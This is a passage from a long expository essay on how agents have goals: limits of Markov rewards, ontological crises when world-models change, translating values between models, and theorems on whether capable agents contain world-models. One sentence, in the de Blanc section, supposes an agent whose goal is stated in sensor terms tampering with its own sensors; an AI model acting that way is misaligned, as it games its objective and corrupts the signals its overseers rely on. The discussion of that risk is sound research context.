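Another reader of the post asked why the agent shouldn't just have two worlds, one in which it presses the button and one in which it doesn't. A utility function on two worlds is trivially computable. Demski replied that the agent sees only whether it has pressed the button *today*, so its worlds must be detailed enough to describe its days. He also suggested adding a small daily reward, so that the agent cares how each day goes as well as about the button, which would require more than two worlds. The two-world suggestion does show that the utility function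 need not be the hard part, but the agent then needs the probability that the button is ever pressed, and the random program makes that just as hard. Demski conceded in the same discussion that he had described a plausible alternative to one view that includes utility functions, and hadn't made much of a case against utility functions as such. When someone wondered why he had brought in computability, he explained that he had combined several points he could have made separately, and had "set up a false dichotomy for illustration".

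### Two left shoes

Many AI systems learn from a *reward function*, which, unlike a utility function, gives out its numbers one step at a time. The agent gradually learns to act in whatever way brings the largest total. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of such a signal. Engineers usually make the reward *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the agent's present situation and action (and sometimes on the situation that results), not on anything that happened earlier.

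Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a designer can convey by such a reward. They proved that she can't convey some tasks, and their simplest case has only two situations and two actions. For example, a robot packs shoes by taking a left or a right shoe from one bin, then a left or a right shoe from a second bin. Its owner wants a pair and doesn't mind which shoe comes first. The robot's situation consists only of which bin it is at. Let the rewards for taking a left or a right shoe be a and b at the first bin, and c and d at the second.

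| What the robot takes | Total reward |
|---|---|
| left, then right | a + d |
| right, then left | b + c |
| left, then left | a + c |
| right, then right | b + d |

The first two totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the last two. Suppose that "left, then right" and "right, then left" are both optimal, so that each has the highest possible total, M. They add up to 2M, so the two mismatched totals must too. Neither mismatched total can be more than M, so both must be exactly M, and two left shoes are as good as a pair. The same sum shows that the owner can't choose rewards that make both ways of getting a pair earn more than either mismatch. Counting the second reward for less than the first makes no difference, because that only rescales c and d.

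No Markov reward can express the task "always move in the same direction" for a robot on a grid if the robot's state is only its position. Abel and colleagues also generated random tasks in small environments, 200 for each setting they tried, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks were inexpressible. Tasks were inexpressible more often when the acceptable ways of behaving differed more from one another. They also found an efficient method that determines whether a suitable reward exists in a given environment and constructs one if it does.

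In practice the owner could give up on one of the two ways and reward only a left shoe at the first bin and a right shoe at the second. The robot would then produce pairs all day. But suppose its gripper slips and it takes a right shoe from the first bin. It will then take another right shoe from the second, because that is what earns the reward there. Like a rat that presses a lever out of habit, the robot produces pairs without being directed at them. It can't be directed at them, because at the second bin nothing in it represents which shoe it already has.

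The obvious fix is to let the robot look in the box. "At the second bin with a left shoe" and "at the second bin with a right shoe" are then different situations, so the owner can reward a right shoe in the first and a left shoe in the second. This reward is Markov and expresses exactly what she wants, and the robot corrects itself after a mistake.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when a Markov reward is possible. They started with preferences about whole histories of what an agent observes and does. If these preferences satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility theory, there is always a reward that fits them, provided that it may depend on the past. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. In general, calculating it requires remembering the entire history, which may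 be more than a finite agent or its designer can do.

A Markov reward can represent the preferences only if they satisfy one more axiom. Roughly, an earlier step may shrink the difference in value between two possible continuations but may not reverse it. The shoe owner's preferences violate this, because after a left shoe she prefers a right one to a left one, and after a right shoe she prefers the opposite. Some attitudes to risk violate it too. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and can then choose to receive 0 or 1. If it cares enough about having a predictable total, it will choose the opposite of what it received, so the total is always 1. To do this it must remember what it received, and giving it that memory solves the problem.

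Memory does not help with every goal. Bowling and colleagues also discuss goals with a constraint. For example, a taxi might have to earn as much as it can while keeping its *average* energy use within a budget. Plan A earns 1 and uses exactly the budget. Plan B earns 3 but goes one unit over, and plan C earns nothing but stays one unit under. The taxi should prefer A to B, since B breaks the budget. But it should prefer a coin toss between B and C to one between A and C, because the first meets the budget on average and earns an average of 1.5, while the second earns only 0.5. No utilities for the three plans can produce both preferences, because if A is worth more than B, an even chance of A or C must be worth more than an even chance of B or C.

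One can respond by calling such preferences irrational or by giving up the idea that a goal is a single number to be maximised. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that several rewards together can pick out any set of fixed ways of behaving. The shoe owner could count left shoes with one reward and right shoes with another, and accept any behaviour that scores at least 1 on both. Two left shoes would fail because they score 2 and 0.

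Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found that a single Markov reward cannot express most tasks with several objectives, or most tasks that involve attitudes to risk. They also considered what they call modal tasks, which researchers had not studied systematically. These concern what is possible as well as what happens, as when someone wants to explore a cave while always being able to get back out. A record of where she went may not show whether she could always have got out. Skalse and Abate proposed special learning algorithms for some of these tasks, so that a designer need not express them as a single reward.

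## What happens to a goal when the agent's picture of the world changes

The shoe-packing robot needed a more detailed picture of its situation before its owner could give it the goal she had in mind, but a more detailed picture can also make an agent lose a goal it already has. Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world-model contains everyday objects, people and pets, and its utility function assigns numbers to arrangements of these things. A prankster then replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function is written to take a list of objects with shapes and colours, so it crashes when it receives particles instead.

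Researchers call this an *ontological crisis*. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a world-model uses to describe the world, and the robot's goal was about things that its new ontology lacks. If the capacity version of the representation requirement is right, the robot no longer has the goal of collecting coins, because it can't represent a coin. Someone who thinks goals are functions can say that the robot still has the goal but can't pursue it, just as a heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping.

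People can learn physics and still pursue their goals. One reader of the essay commented that learning about atoms had not made it any harder to eat apples. Dai thinks this is because people keep their everyday model and use physics only for particular questions. They have never had to work out which movements of particles are pain, or which are themselves.

### Losing a god and losing a self

LessWrong's wiki page *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith as a clear human example. Suppose that Ruth has spent her life trying to please God and then stops believing. According to the page, goals like hers suddenly become obsolete, or even nonsense. Dai doubts that this is much of an ontological crisis, because Ruth's new model still contains herself, other people and inanimate matter, and differs from the old one only in having no gods.

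Dai is right that Ruth's goal still makes sense. She knows what pleasing God would have been, just as someone can know what a two-ton diamond would be, but she now thinks nothing she does can achieve it. So her other preferences may matter much more. A comment on Dai's essay describes someone who cares about avoiding God's displeasure above everything else, so that other considerations only break ties. If Ruth was like this, her fondness for her garden never decided anything important, and now it might decide where she lives. That could feel like a crisis even though she understands every term in her old goal.

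Goals that involve personal identity are harder. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that being the same person over time consists only in facts about things like bodies, brains, memories and intentions. Suppose surgeons put each half of Omar's brain into a different body, and both people who wake up remember his life and intend to carry on with it. Omar cannot be both of them, because they are two people, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. He has always wanted to survive, and has always assumed that anyone in the future either is him or isn't. Would the operation give him what he wants? Parfit thought psychological continuity is what matters, and it can connect Omar to two people at once. Parfit found this view liberating, but someone else could accept the same facts and find them appalling.

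Another comment on Dai's essay distinguishes things that turn out not to be *real*, like Ruth's God, from things that turn out not to be *fundamental*, like Omar. It argues that only the unreal things pose a serious problem, because anything real consists of more basic things, and we can restate a goal about it in terms of those. But Omar could know everything about what he consists of and still not know which futures would count as his surviving, so that knowledge would not be enough to restate a goal of surviving.

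### A corridor with an extra square

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) proposed a method for carrying a goal from one model to another. His models have a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and that state determines what the agent senses. Both the move and the sensing may be partly random.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end. It can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so square 4 has a utility of 1 and the others 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

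To evaluate the new squares, the agent needs a map φ that gives, for each new square, a probability for each old one. The utility of a new square s is then the average utility of the old squares that it maps to:

U_new(s) = sum over old squares t of φ(t given s) × U_old(t).

De Blanc wanted the map to depend on how the two models work, not on how their states are labelled. He therefore added a second map, from old squares to new ones, and looked for the pair of maps that would let each model imitate the other best. For example, one can translate a new square into the old model, use that model to predict what happens if the agent moves right, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. De Blanc measured the error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is large when the translated prediction gives a low probability to what the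 new model predicts. He added up the errors for every square, both moves and the agent's sensations, did the same in the other direction, and had a program adjust the maps to reduce the total.

The program found several solutions that it could not improve by small changes. The table shows the best map from ten runs. The last column shows the same map applied to a different goal, standing on old square 3.

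| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent should go to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. With the other goal, standing on the new middle square is worth about half as much as success, although nothing in the old goal implied that anything was half a success. The middle square gets this value because it has no counterpart in the old model.

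The map also works worst for this square. An agent that moves right from it is certain to reach square 4, but the translated prediction gives square 4 a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715 = 0.36, and gives square 5 about 0.50. The divergence is therefore −ln 0.36, or about 1.02, whereas for a move right from square 4 it is 0. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, but for the middle square the probability of returning to the same square is only 0.276.

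De Blanc admits that his method is ad hoc. He counts errors about where the agent will be and errors about what it will sense equally, and weighting them differently might produce a different map. A more basic problem is that "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" described the same square in the old corridor but describe squares 5 and 4 in the new one. De Blanc's map chooses square 5, where the agent senses that it is at the right end. But if the owner wanted the agent on the original square because she had put a charging socket three steps from the left end, it should go to square 4. De Blanc mentions square 4 as a possible answer, though he thinks it stretches plausibility. The utility function can't determine which square is right, because it assigns a number to a square without recording what was good about being there.

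A designer could avoid this problem by stating the goal in terms of what the agent senses, since its sensors stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers usually care about the world outside the agent, and an agent with such a goal might tamper with its own sensors.

### Happy ghosts

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) raises a similar difficulty about two agents with different models, such as a person and an AI trying to help. Most of what people care about is *latent variables*, which they infer rather than observe directly. We infer that a stranger is happy from her smile, though it might be a grimace. But we want her to be happy, not just to look happy. A man whose sister went missing ten years ago may hope that she has had a good life since, though he will never find out.

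People want certain variables to actually have certain values, but those variables belong to their own models of the world. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy. An AI would not fulfil his desire by convincing him that they are, but there are no ghosts for it to make happy. If it uses his model of the world, it will make bad predictions, and if it uses its own, it will have no variable for the happiness of ghosts. Asking him may not help either. If the AI shows him pictures of possible worlds to rank, he will mark down those in which he notices an atrocity, and the AI may conclude that he objects only to atrocities he hears about.

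Wentworth says that it is a "type error" to talk of one's values actually being satisfied. This seems too strong, even when the values concern ghosts. The man's desire has a condition of fulfilment, even though nothing meets it. Wentworth himself also says that many latent variables do seem to correspond to something in the world. For example, examining one tree tells us something about other trees, and an alien with a very different model could notice the same pattern.

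Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one agent's variable is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another's model. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two well-separated regions of a tank of gas, but explain them with different variables. Alice uses temperature. Her variable meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- Once she knows the temperature, the details of one region tell her nothing more about the other.
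- She can work out the temperature from either region alone.

Bob's variable only has to meet the condition about details. Wentworth and Lorell prove that anyone who knows its value can then work out the temperature. Roughly, this is because both regions carry the information about temperature, and Bob's variable must include all the information they share. The result also requires Alice's variable to meet her other condition, because Bob might choose the complete state of the left-hand region as his variable. Alice's variable is certain to be recoverable from that state only if she could have worked it out from the left-hand region alone.

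The result also holds approximately. Suppose Bob describes a coin by its exact bias, while Alice cares only about which side comes up more often in a thousand tosses. The same side will usually come up more often in a second thousand tosses, unless the coin is very nearly fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who knows the bias has, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side comes up more often, compared with one bit for a single toss of a fair coin. So if Alice wants that side to be heads, Bob's model can nearly always represent whether she will get her wish.

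This result is encouraging for goals about warmth, but it doesn't help with goals about ghosts, because it assumes that the two agents make the same predictions. Someone who believes in ghosts expects things that other people do not. People often change their ontology because the new one predicts better, and the theorem then covers only the parts of the world that the old one already predicted correctly. Wentworth and Lorell add that variables like Alice's do not always exist.

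### Taylor's argument from ontological change

Jessica Taylor uses the difficulty of translating goals to argue that what an agent wants is not independent of how intelligent it is. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. More intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies.
2. It is most natural to state a utility function in terms of an ontology.
3. Nobody knows a satisfactory way to carry an old utility function over to a new ontology.
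4. So an agent's utility function is correlated with its intelligence.

Taylor argues against a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that combining a goal with high intelligence is no harder than the difficulty of pursuing that goal implies. She does not claim that all very intelligent agents would want the same things.

The third step depends on new models sometimes contradicting old ones. If they only added detail, each old state would correspond to a group of new ones, and the agent could give every state in the group the old state's utility. Taylor says that the great changes in physics did more than add detail. Relativity also contradicts Newton's mechanics, so matching the two requires what she calls a "warp". Similarly, someone who is wrong about which rooms in a house are connected cannot correct the floor plan by drawing in the furniture. One could define a measure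 of warping and choose the mapping between models that warps least, which is roughly what de Blanc did. Taylor asks why anyone should think the measure is a good one, since choosing a measure seems to her more like having a preference than like being rational. The corridor example supports her, because whether the agent should go to square 4 or square 5 depends on what its owner wanted.

Her example of a goal that an agent might outgrow as it becomes more intelligent is making paperclips. She thinks paperclips seem most relevant at roughly the human level of intelligence and become a less natural category above it. But a physicist who knows what paperclips are made of can still recognize one, and a mind that could no longer think about paperclips would have a worse model of offices. An intelligent agent can usually keep its old concepts alongside the new ones and go on stating its goals in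 the old terms.

The argument is more convincing about borderline cases, such as a clip that is too small to hold paper or one that exists only in a simulation. The more an agent knows and can make, the more of these cases it will have to decide, and its original goal may not determine whether they count as paperclips. Intelligence may therefore affect the details of what an agent wants even if it never makes the agent give up paperclips.

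Gillis draws a bolder conclusion in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*. Gillis thinks an AI could become powerful very quickly only by doing pioneering science, which requires an openness to radical rethinking that would leave its values open to change too. On this view, an AI firmly attached to paperclips would lack this openness and gain power slowly enough for people to notice it and stop it. But an agent can question its beliefs about physics without questioning its goals, just as physicists gave up absolute time and still loved their children.

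Dai replied to Taylor that her dissatisfaction with the existing methods is very weak evidence that no good method exists. His 2012 essay suggested that there might be a general procedure for moving from any ontology to any other, which could solve many ethical problems at once. This is a fair reply to the third step, but it doesn't explain how anyone would recognise the right procedure. Dai also took seriously the possibility that no procedure is principled enough to satisfy people who dislike moral arbitrariness. A comment on his essay points out that there are too many possible translations. If the only requirement is that the robot still collects change in an ordinary house, a great many utility functions over particles meet it.

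### Heat, caloric and lemonade

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a default rule that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should feel about Y as we felt about X. He imagines people who want the world to be warm, not merely to feel warm themselves, and who then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky thinks they have lost nothing and need not despair that nothing is *really* warm. A hot bath still has as much heat as it ever did, and that heat consists of the particles' motion.

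Other cases are less simple. If these people had also valued the "heat" of chilli peppers, they would have to decide whether to go on valuing two quite different things. Or they might have believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and built a moral theory around that fluid. On learning that caloric doesn't exist, they could look for whatever is most like it, perhaps electricity, but Yudkowsky finds it more appealing to go back to the liking for warmth they had before the theory. Similarly, someone who thought that goodness was whatever God wanted could despair, look for the nearest thing to a god, or, as Yudkowsky again prefers, go back to the feelings they had before the theory and ask what those feelings fit in a world without God.

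A commenter on the proposal asks whether you should bring lemonade to someone who has asked for orange juice when there is no orange juice in the refrigerator. Bringing it may be kind, but the person still won't have what they asked for. Similarly, if Ruth takes up helping her neighbours, this may satisfy whatever once made her want to please God, but it is a different goal.

Yudkowsky accepts that someone who stopped caring about warmth altogether would be as consistent as someone who now valued the motion of particles. He argues for rescuing the value, as the second person does, because undecided people will find that option more attractive. This is advice about what to want next, and it does not show that the old goal has survived.

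### Trying to avoid translation

An agent's goal would never need translating if it were stated in terms that no discovery could remove. A review published with *The Pointers Problem* suggests giving the agent a rough model that it never abandons and stating its goal in terms of that model. The agent could then consider only hypotheses that came with a rule for interpreting their states in the rough model. Dai's robot, for example, would consider only physical theories that came with a rule for identifying which particles make up a coin. The robot would never crash, but it could not accept a theory in which nothing corresponded to a coin, however good the evidence.

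Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* looks for a way to state goals that would suit any physics. Hypotheses may describe the physical world in different ways, but a mathematical operation identifies, roughly, which computations the universe runs under each one. The agent's goal concerns only those computations and their results. For example, the agent might care whether the universe ever runs the program that amounts to the agent seeing a green room, wherever that happens and whatever the room is made of.

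In this theory, running more computations can never make things worse, so nothing could be worse than the destruction of the universe, and for a selfish agent nothing could be worse than death. Many people, however, think that some lives are worse than no life at all. The discussion published with the theory calls this the strongest objection to it and says that every known answer requires accepting something strange. People would also still need translation under this theory, because somebody would have to say which computations amount to a warm summer.

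If an agent's utilities belong to complete physical worlds, as in the view that *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* attacks, then a new physics takes away everything it had ranked. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory they belong to propositions like "the summer is warm", so the agent can keep them and add others. Suppose that Ruth gives a prayer that God hears a value of 100, a prayer that nobody hears a value of 2, and an hour in the garden a value of 10. While she thinks it is an even chance that God hears her, prayer is worth

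0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 2 = 51.

When the probability falls to 0.01, it is worth

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98,

so she gardens instead. She has changed only her beliefs, which supports Dai's view of her case. But the theory is less useful to Omar. "Two people wake up, each with half of my brain" is a new proposition for him, and his old desirabilities do not imply a value for it.

Decision theorists have studied how a person's probabilities and utilities should change when they think of a possibility for the first time. "Reverse Bayesianism" (2013), by Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, gives conditions under which the old probabilities keep their proportions and the utilities of old outcomes stay the same. Suppose a patient thinks a drug has a 0.6 chance of curing him, which he values at 10, and a 0.4 chance of doing nothing, which he values at 0. He then learns that it can also cause deafness,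 and gives this a probability of 0.1. Under those conditions, the other two possibilities share the remaining 0.9 in the old ratio of three to two, and he still values them at 10 and 0.

| Outcome | Utility | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure | 10 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| No effect | 0 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Deafness | −40 | not considered | 0.1 |
| Expected utility of the drug | | 6 | 1.4 |

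Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have objected that the old proportions need not stay the same, because becoming aware of a possibility can change how likely the others seem. For example, a drug strong enough to damage hearing may also be more likely to work. The theory's treatment of utilities matters more for the patient's goals. It assumes that the old utilities carry over and leaves him free to choose the utility of the new outcome. He wants a cure as much as before, and he has to work out for himself how bad it would be to go deaf. The assumption is reasonable here because he still understands "cure" in the same way. But Omar's discovery casts doubt on what he meant by "survive", and no assumption about keeping the old utilities can settle that.

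### Whether it is still the same goal

People who valued warmth before they learned that it is the motion of particles have the same goal afterwards. They had been enjoying that motion and trying to bring it about all along, just as Putnam's man in 1750 wanted H2O without knowing any chemistry, so nobody has to choose a translation of their goal. Ruth's old goal doesn't need a translation either, because she still understands it and only thinks it hopeless.

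The hard cases are those where several new goals agree with the old one in every situation the agent had considered. "Be at the right end" and "be three steps from the left end" both agree with the old goal in the corridor. "Have exactly one successor" and "have at least one" both agree with it in Omar's life so far. Asking the agent afterwards doesn't help, because it will approve of whichever goal it has adopted.

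A better question is what the agent wanted the thing for, or what it liked about it. Abram Demski has suggested that how to deal with such a change depends on the agent's own preferences, so nobody should impose a solution from outside. Those preferences may be enough to settle the matter. If Omar wants to survive so that somebody will finish his novel and look after his daughter, two successors will do at least as well as one. If he wants to survive for no further reason, there may be no fact about which of the new goals he had all along, and he will have to choose. De Blanc's agent has only a number attached to a square and no reasons to consult, so whoever chooses its map also chooses part of its goal.

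## World-models and goal representations in AI systems

De Blanc's agent has its goal because somebody attached a number to each square. Most current AI systems learn from data instead, and nobody writes a goal or a world-model into them directly. An engineer can see every number in a trained network and still not know what, if anything, the numbers represent. Evidence comes from theorems showing that certain skills require a world-model, and from experiments that examine networks' internals or behaviour for signs that the networks represent what they pursue.

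### The good regulator theorem

The oldest such theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that their structures match.

Suppose that a cold day leaves a room at 10 degrees, a mild day at 15 and a warm day at 20, and that the three kinds of day are equally common. A heater adds 10 degrees on its high setting, 5 on low and nothing when off. The regulator sees the weather and picks a setting. Conant and Ashby measured its success by the entropy of the result,

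H = −(sum over temperatures t of p(t) × log₂ p(t)),

which is 0 if the room is always at the same temperature and rises as the temperature becomes harder to predict. If the heater is always off, H is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the regulator picks high on cold days, low on mild days and off on warm days, the room is always at 20 and H is 0.

If the heater had two high settings that did exactly the same thing, a regulator could toss a coin between them on cold days and H would still be 0. Requiring the regulator to be as simple as possible rules out the coin toss. The best and simplest regulator has one setting for each kind of weather, and Conant and Ashby counted this rule as a model of the weather.

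This is much less than their title promises. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth says their paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has ever seen in mathematics. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem covers only good regulators that are not needlessly complex. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that the rule may assign the same action to every state. If the room is so well insulated that it stays at 20 whatever the weather, the best regulator leaves the heater off and ignores the weather, yet by this standard it has a model of the weather. Low entropy is also a strange definition of success, since a machine that kept the room at freezing point every day would also score 0.

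Virgo and colleagues prove something closer to the slogan by changing what "model" means. An observer first decides which conditions count as good, such as a room between 19 and 25 degrees. A machine is a good regulator if, once it and the room are in a suitable combination of states, conditions stay good. The observer can then interpret the machine's inner state as a belief about the room. Suppose a thermostat's heating is on only while the room is between 19 and 24 degrees, and off only while it is between 20 and 25. When the heating is on, the observer can say that the thermostat believes the room is between 19 and 24 degrees, and this "belief" changes sensibly when the sensor trips the switch.

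Every good regulator can be interpreted as having a goal and beliefs, but the interpretation may be trivial. A heater that has no switch but happens to suit its room can be said to always believe that the room is comfortable. The goal and beliefs also depend on the observer's choices, so another observer could attribute different ones to the same machine. The new theorem therefore does not answer Müller's objection about the Weather Rock, that a thing can carry information for us without representing anything to itself.

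### Reading a world-model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues set a much more demanding standard for success, which requires an agent to be able to pursue many different goals, including long ones. They ask whether an agent could meet this standard without a model of the world, as Brooks recommended.

They assume a world with finitely many states, in which the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and a world-model is a set of estimates of these probabilities. A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such lists. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible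 chance, where δ is 0 for a perfect agent.

Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup on 70 per cent of tries. Ines, who has never seen the gripper work, wants to find out this number. She isn't allowed to look inside the robot, but she can give it goals. She tells it either to press the left button and then pick up the cup at most r times in ten tries, or to press the right button and then pick it up more than r times in ten tries. The robot cannot change the odds on any try, so all it can do is pick the likelier option, and the first button it presses shows Ines which one that is.

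| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r successes | Button a perfect robot presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

The robot switches buttons between r = 6 and r = 7. It would do so only if the gripper's success rate were between about 0.65 and 0.74, so Ines now knows the rate fairly well. If the robot is only guaranteed to have half the best possible chance (a δ of 0.5), it may press the wrong button when r is 6 or 7, because the worse button's chance there is more than half the better one's. It can't press the wrong one at 5 or 8, so Ines can still estimate the rate, but less precisely.

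Richens and colleagues prove that, if P is the true probability, an estimate made in this way is off by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a P of 0.7, this gives the following limits on the error.

| Number of sub-goals, n | Perfect agent (δ = 0) | Half the best chance (δ = 0.5) | A tenth of the best chance (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.20 |
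| 1,001 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.065 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must still have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. However, the model can be poor for rare events. If an event happens once in a thousand times, the limit on the model's error for a perfect agent with 101 sub-goals is about 0.0045, more than four times the event's probability.

The result does not apply to short-sighted agents. A robot that only has to bring something about at the next step needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If one button opens the door 70 per cent of the time and another opens it 60 per cent of the time, the robot presses the first, and it would do the same if the figures were 20 and 10. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can work out anything about the probabilities from such an agent's choices. We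 also have no reason to expect a world-model in a thermostat, which has one goal and never looks ahead.

They also tried the method on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. They trained these agents on records of random actions in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. At every amount of training and every goal length, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of goal the agents could handle well on average.

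### Blindfolds, coin tosses and patchy skill

Real agents seldom see everything, and many act partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to both cases, provided that δ is below a half. This limit is needed because an agent that always had half the best possible chance of success could settle each of Ines's questions by tossing a coin, and she would learn nothing.

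Cifuentes also needs fewer and simpler goals. "At most seven successes in ten tries" is a choice between 968 lists, one for each order in which the successes and failures could come. Cifuentes uses choices between only two lists. If a gripper works 30 per cent of the time, the robot should prefer trying for three failures in a row (a chance of 0.34) to trying for one success (0.30), but should prefer one success to four failures in a row (0.24). Only a success rate between about 0.28 and 0.32 produces both preferences.

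His extension has the odd consequence that a robot with no working sensors can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. For the goals used in the proof, the robot can do as well as possible by moving at random, as long as it first picks the likelier option, which requires it to have the odds right. It is then as competent as its situation allows, but it fails the adequacy version of the representation requirement because it can't tell fulfilment from failure. Cifuentes notes that the oddity disappears if we state goals in terms of what the agent observes, but then an agent can sometimes be optimal without knowing the world behind its observations.

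A more damaging criticism is that no realistic agent is competent in the sense that Richens and colleagues require. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that, for any δ below 1, an imperfect agent that chooses by its present state alone will fail this requirement on some sufficiently long goal. For example, an agent that does 99 per cent as well as possible at one task does less than half as well as possible at a goal that requires succeeding at that task 69 times in a row.

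Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone. When the agent does well on these goals, they get a tighter limit on the error. For a P of 0.7, ten sub-goals and a δ of 0.05, the limit is about 0.06, compared with 0.22 from the original formula. But their procedure for certifying a transition takes the true probability as an input and checks the agent's choices against it. It confirms that an agent is right about something we already know, so Ines couldn't have used it to learn about the gripper.

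A world-model that is accurate only in places is more plausible than a complete one. An agent may succeed in a web shop because it models the login and checkout pages correctly, while being very wrong about pages it never visits.

### A timetable without speeds

A world-model that Ines can recover from a robot's choices might be only implicit in the robot, as train speeds are implicit in a railway timetable and a map. Anyone with both can work out how fast each train goes, but the timetable doesn't list speeds, and a clerk who reads out departure times from it need not have thought about them. In principle, the robot could run on a huge table that lists an action for every goal and every history. Ines could work out the gripper's success rate from this robot's choices as well as from any other robot's, but no state in the robot would represent that rate.

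Richens and colleagues accept this. They say their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world-model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) makes an even narrower claim, about how much information a policy carries but not what form it takes. It shows that a policy that is optimal for a reward carries n log m bits of information about its world, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions available in each. For a world of 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits.

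No real machine could plausibly store a table covering every goal and history, because there are far too many. A network that handles them all with limited memory must exploit what they have in common, most obviously the world. This makes it likely that capable general agents have internal states corresponding to parts of their world, but that conclusion relies on the limits of memory and doesn't follow from the theorem alone.

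In their theorem, Richens and colleagues give the agent its goal as an input, and the same agent must act differently when given a different goal. Something in the agent must therefore vary with the goal, whereas nothing in Brooks's robot Allen did. Richens and colleagues assume this about the agent. They prove that an agent that can take on many goals needs knowledge of its world, but they leave open whether an agent with one fixed goal must represent that goal.

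Nor can one usually recover both the goal and the world-model by watching. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains this in discussing an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt. An agent must choose between two treatments, and a hidden factor determines which one works. Suppose that treatment A can cure a patient only when the factor is absent and treatment B only when it is present. Experimenters raise the probability of the factor step by step, and the agent changes from A to B when it reaches 0.4. At that point the two treatments must be equally good by the agent's lights, so

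0.6 × (cure rate of A) = 0.4 × (cure rate of B),

and the agent is acting as if A, when it can work, works two thirds as often as B. This inference relies on knowing that the agent wants cures. If it cared half as much again about patients who have the factor, the same behaviour would imply that the two cure rates were equal. Rosa and Carla, whose choices of stock were the same although their beliefs and values differed, presented the same problem.

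Levine also suggests rewiring a thermostat so that it controls an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and the room gets colder. The thermostat's goal, if it has one, depends entirely on the wiring around it. To keep succeeding after being told of such changes, an agent would need to keep track of what its actions cause.

### A plan inside a Sokoban player

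To find out whether a network has a state that stands for something, researchers usually train a *probe*, a simple program that predicts that thing from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information. But as Richens and colleagues point out, it can be unclear whether the network, the probe or the two together computed it. A better test is to change the state and see whether the network behaves as if the thing itself had changed.

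Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did both. They studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so one pushed into the wrong corner is stuck for good, and thinking ahead helps. The network learned by trial and error, and its designers gave it no world-model or planning routine.

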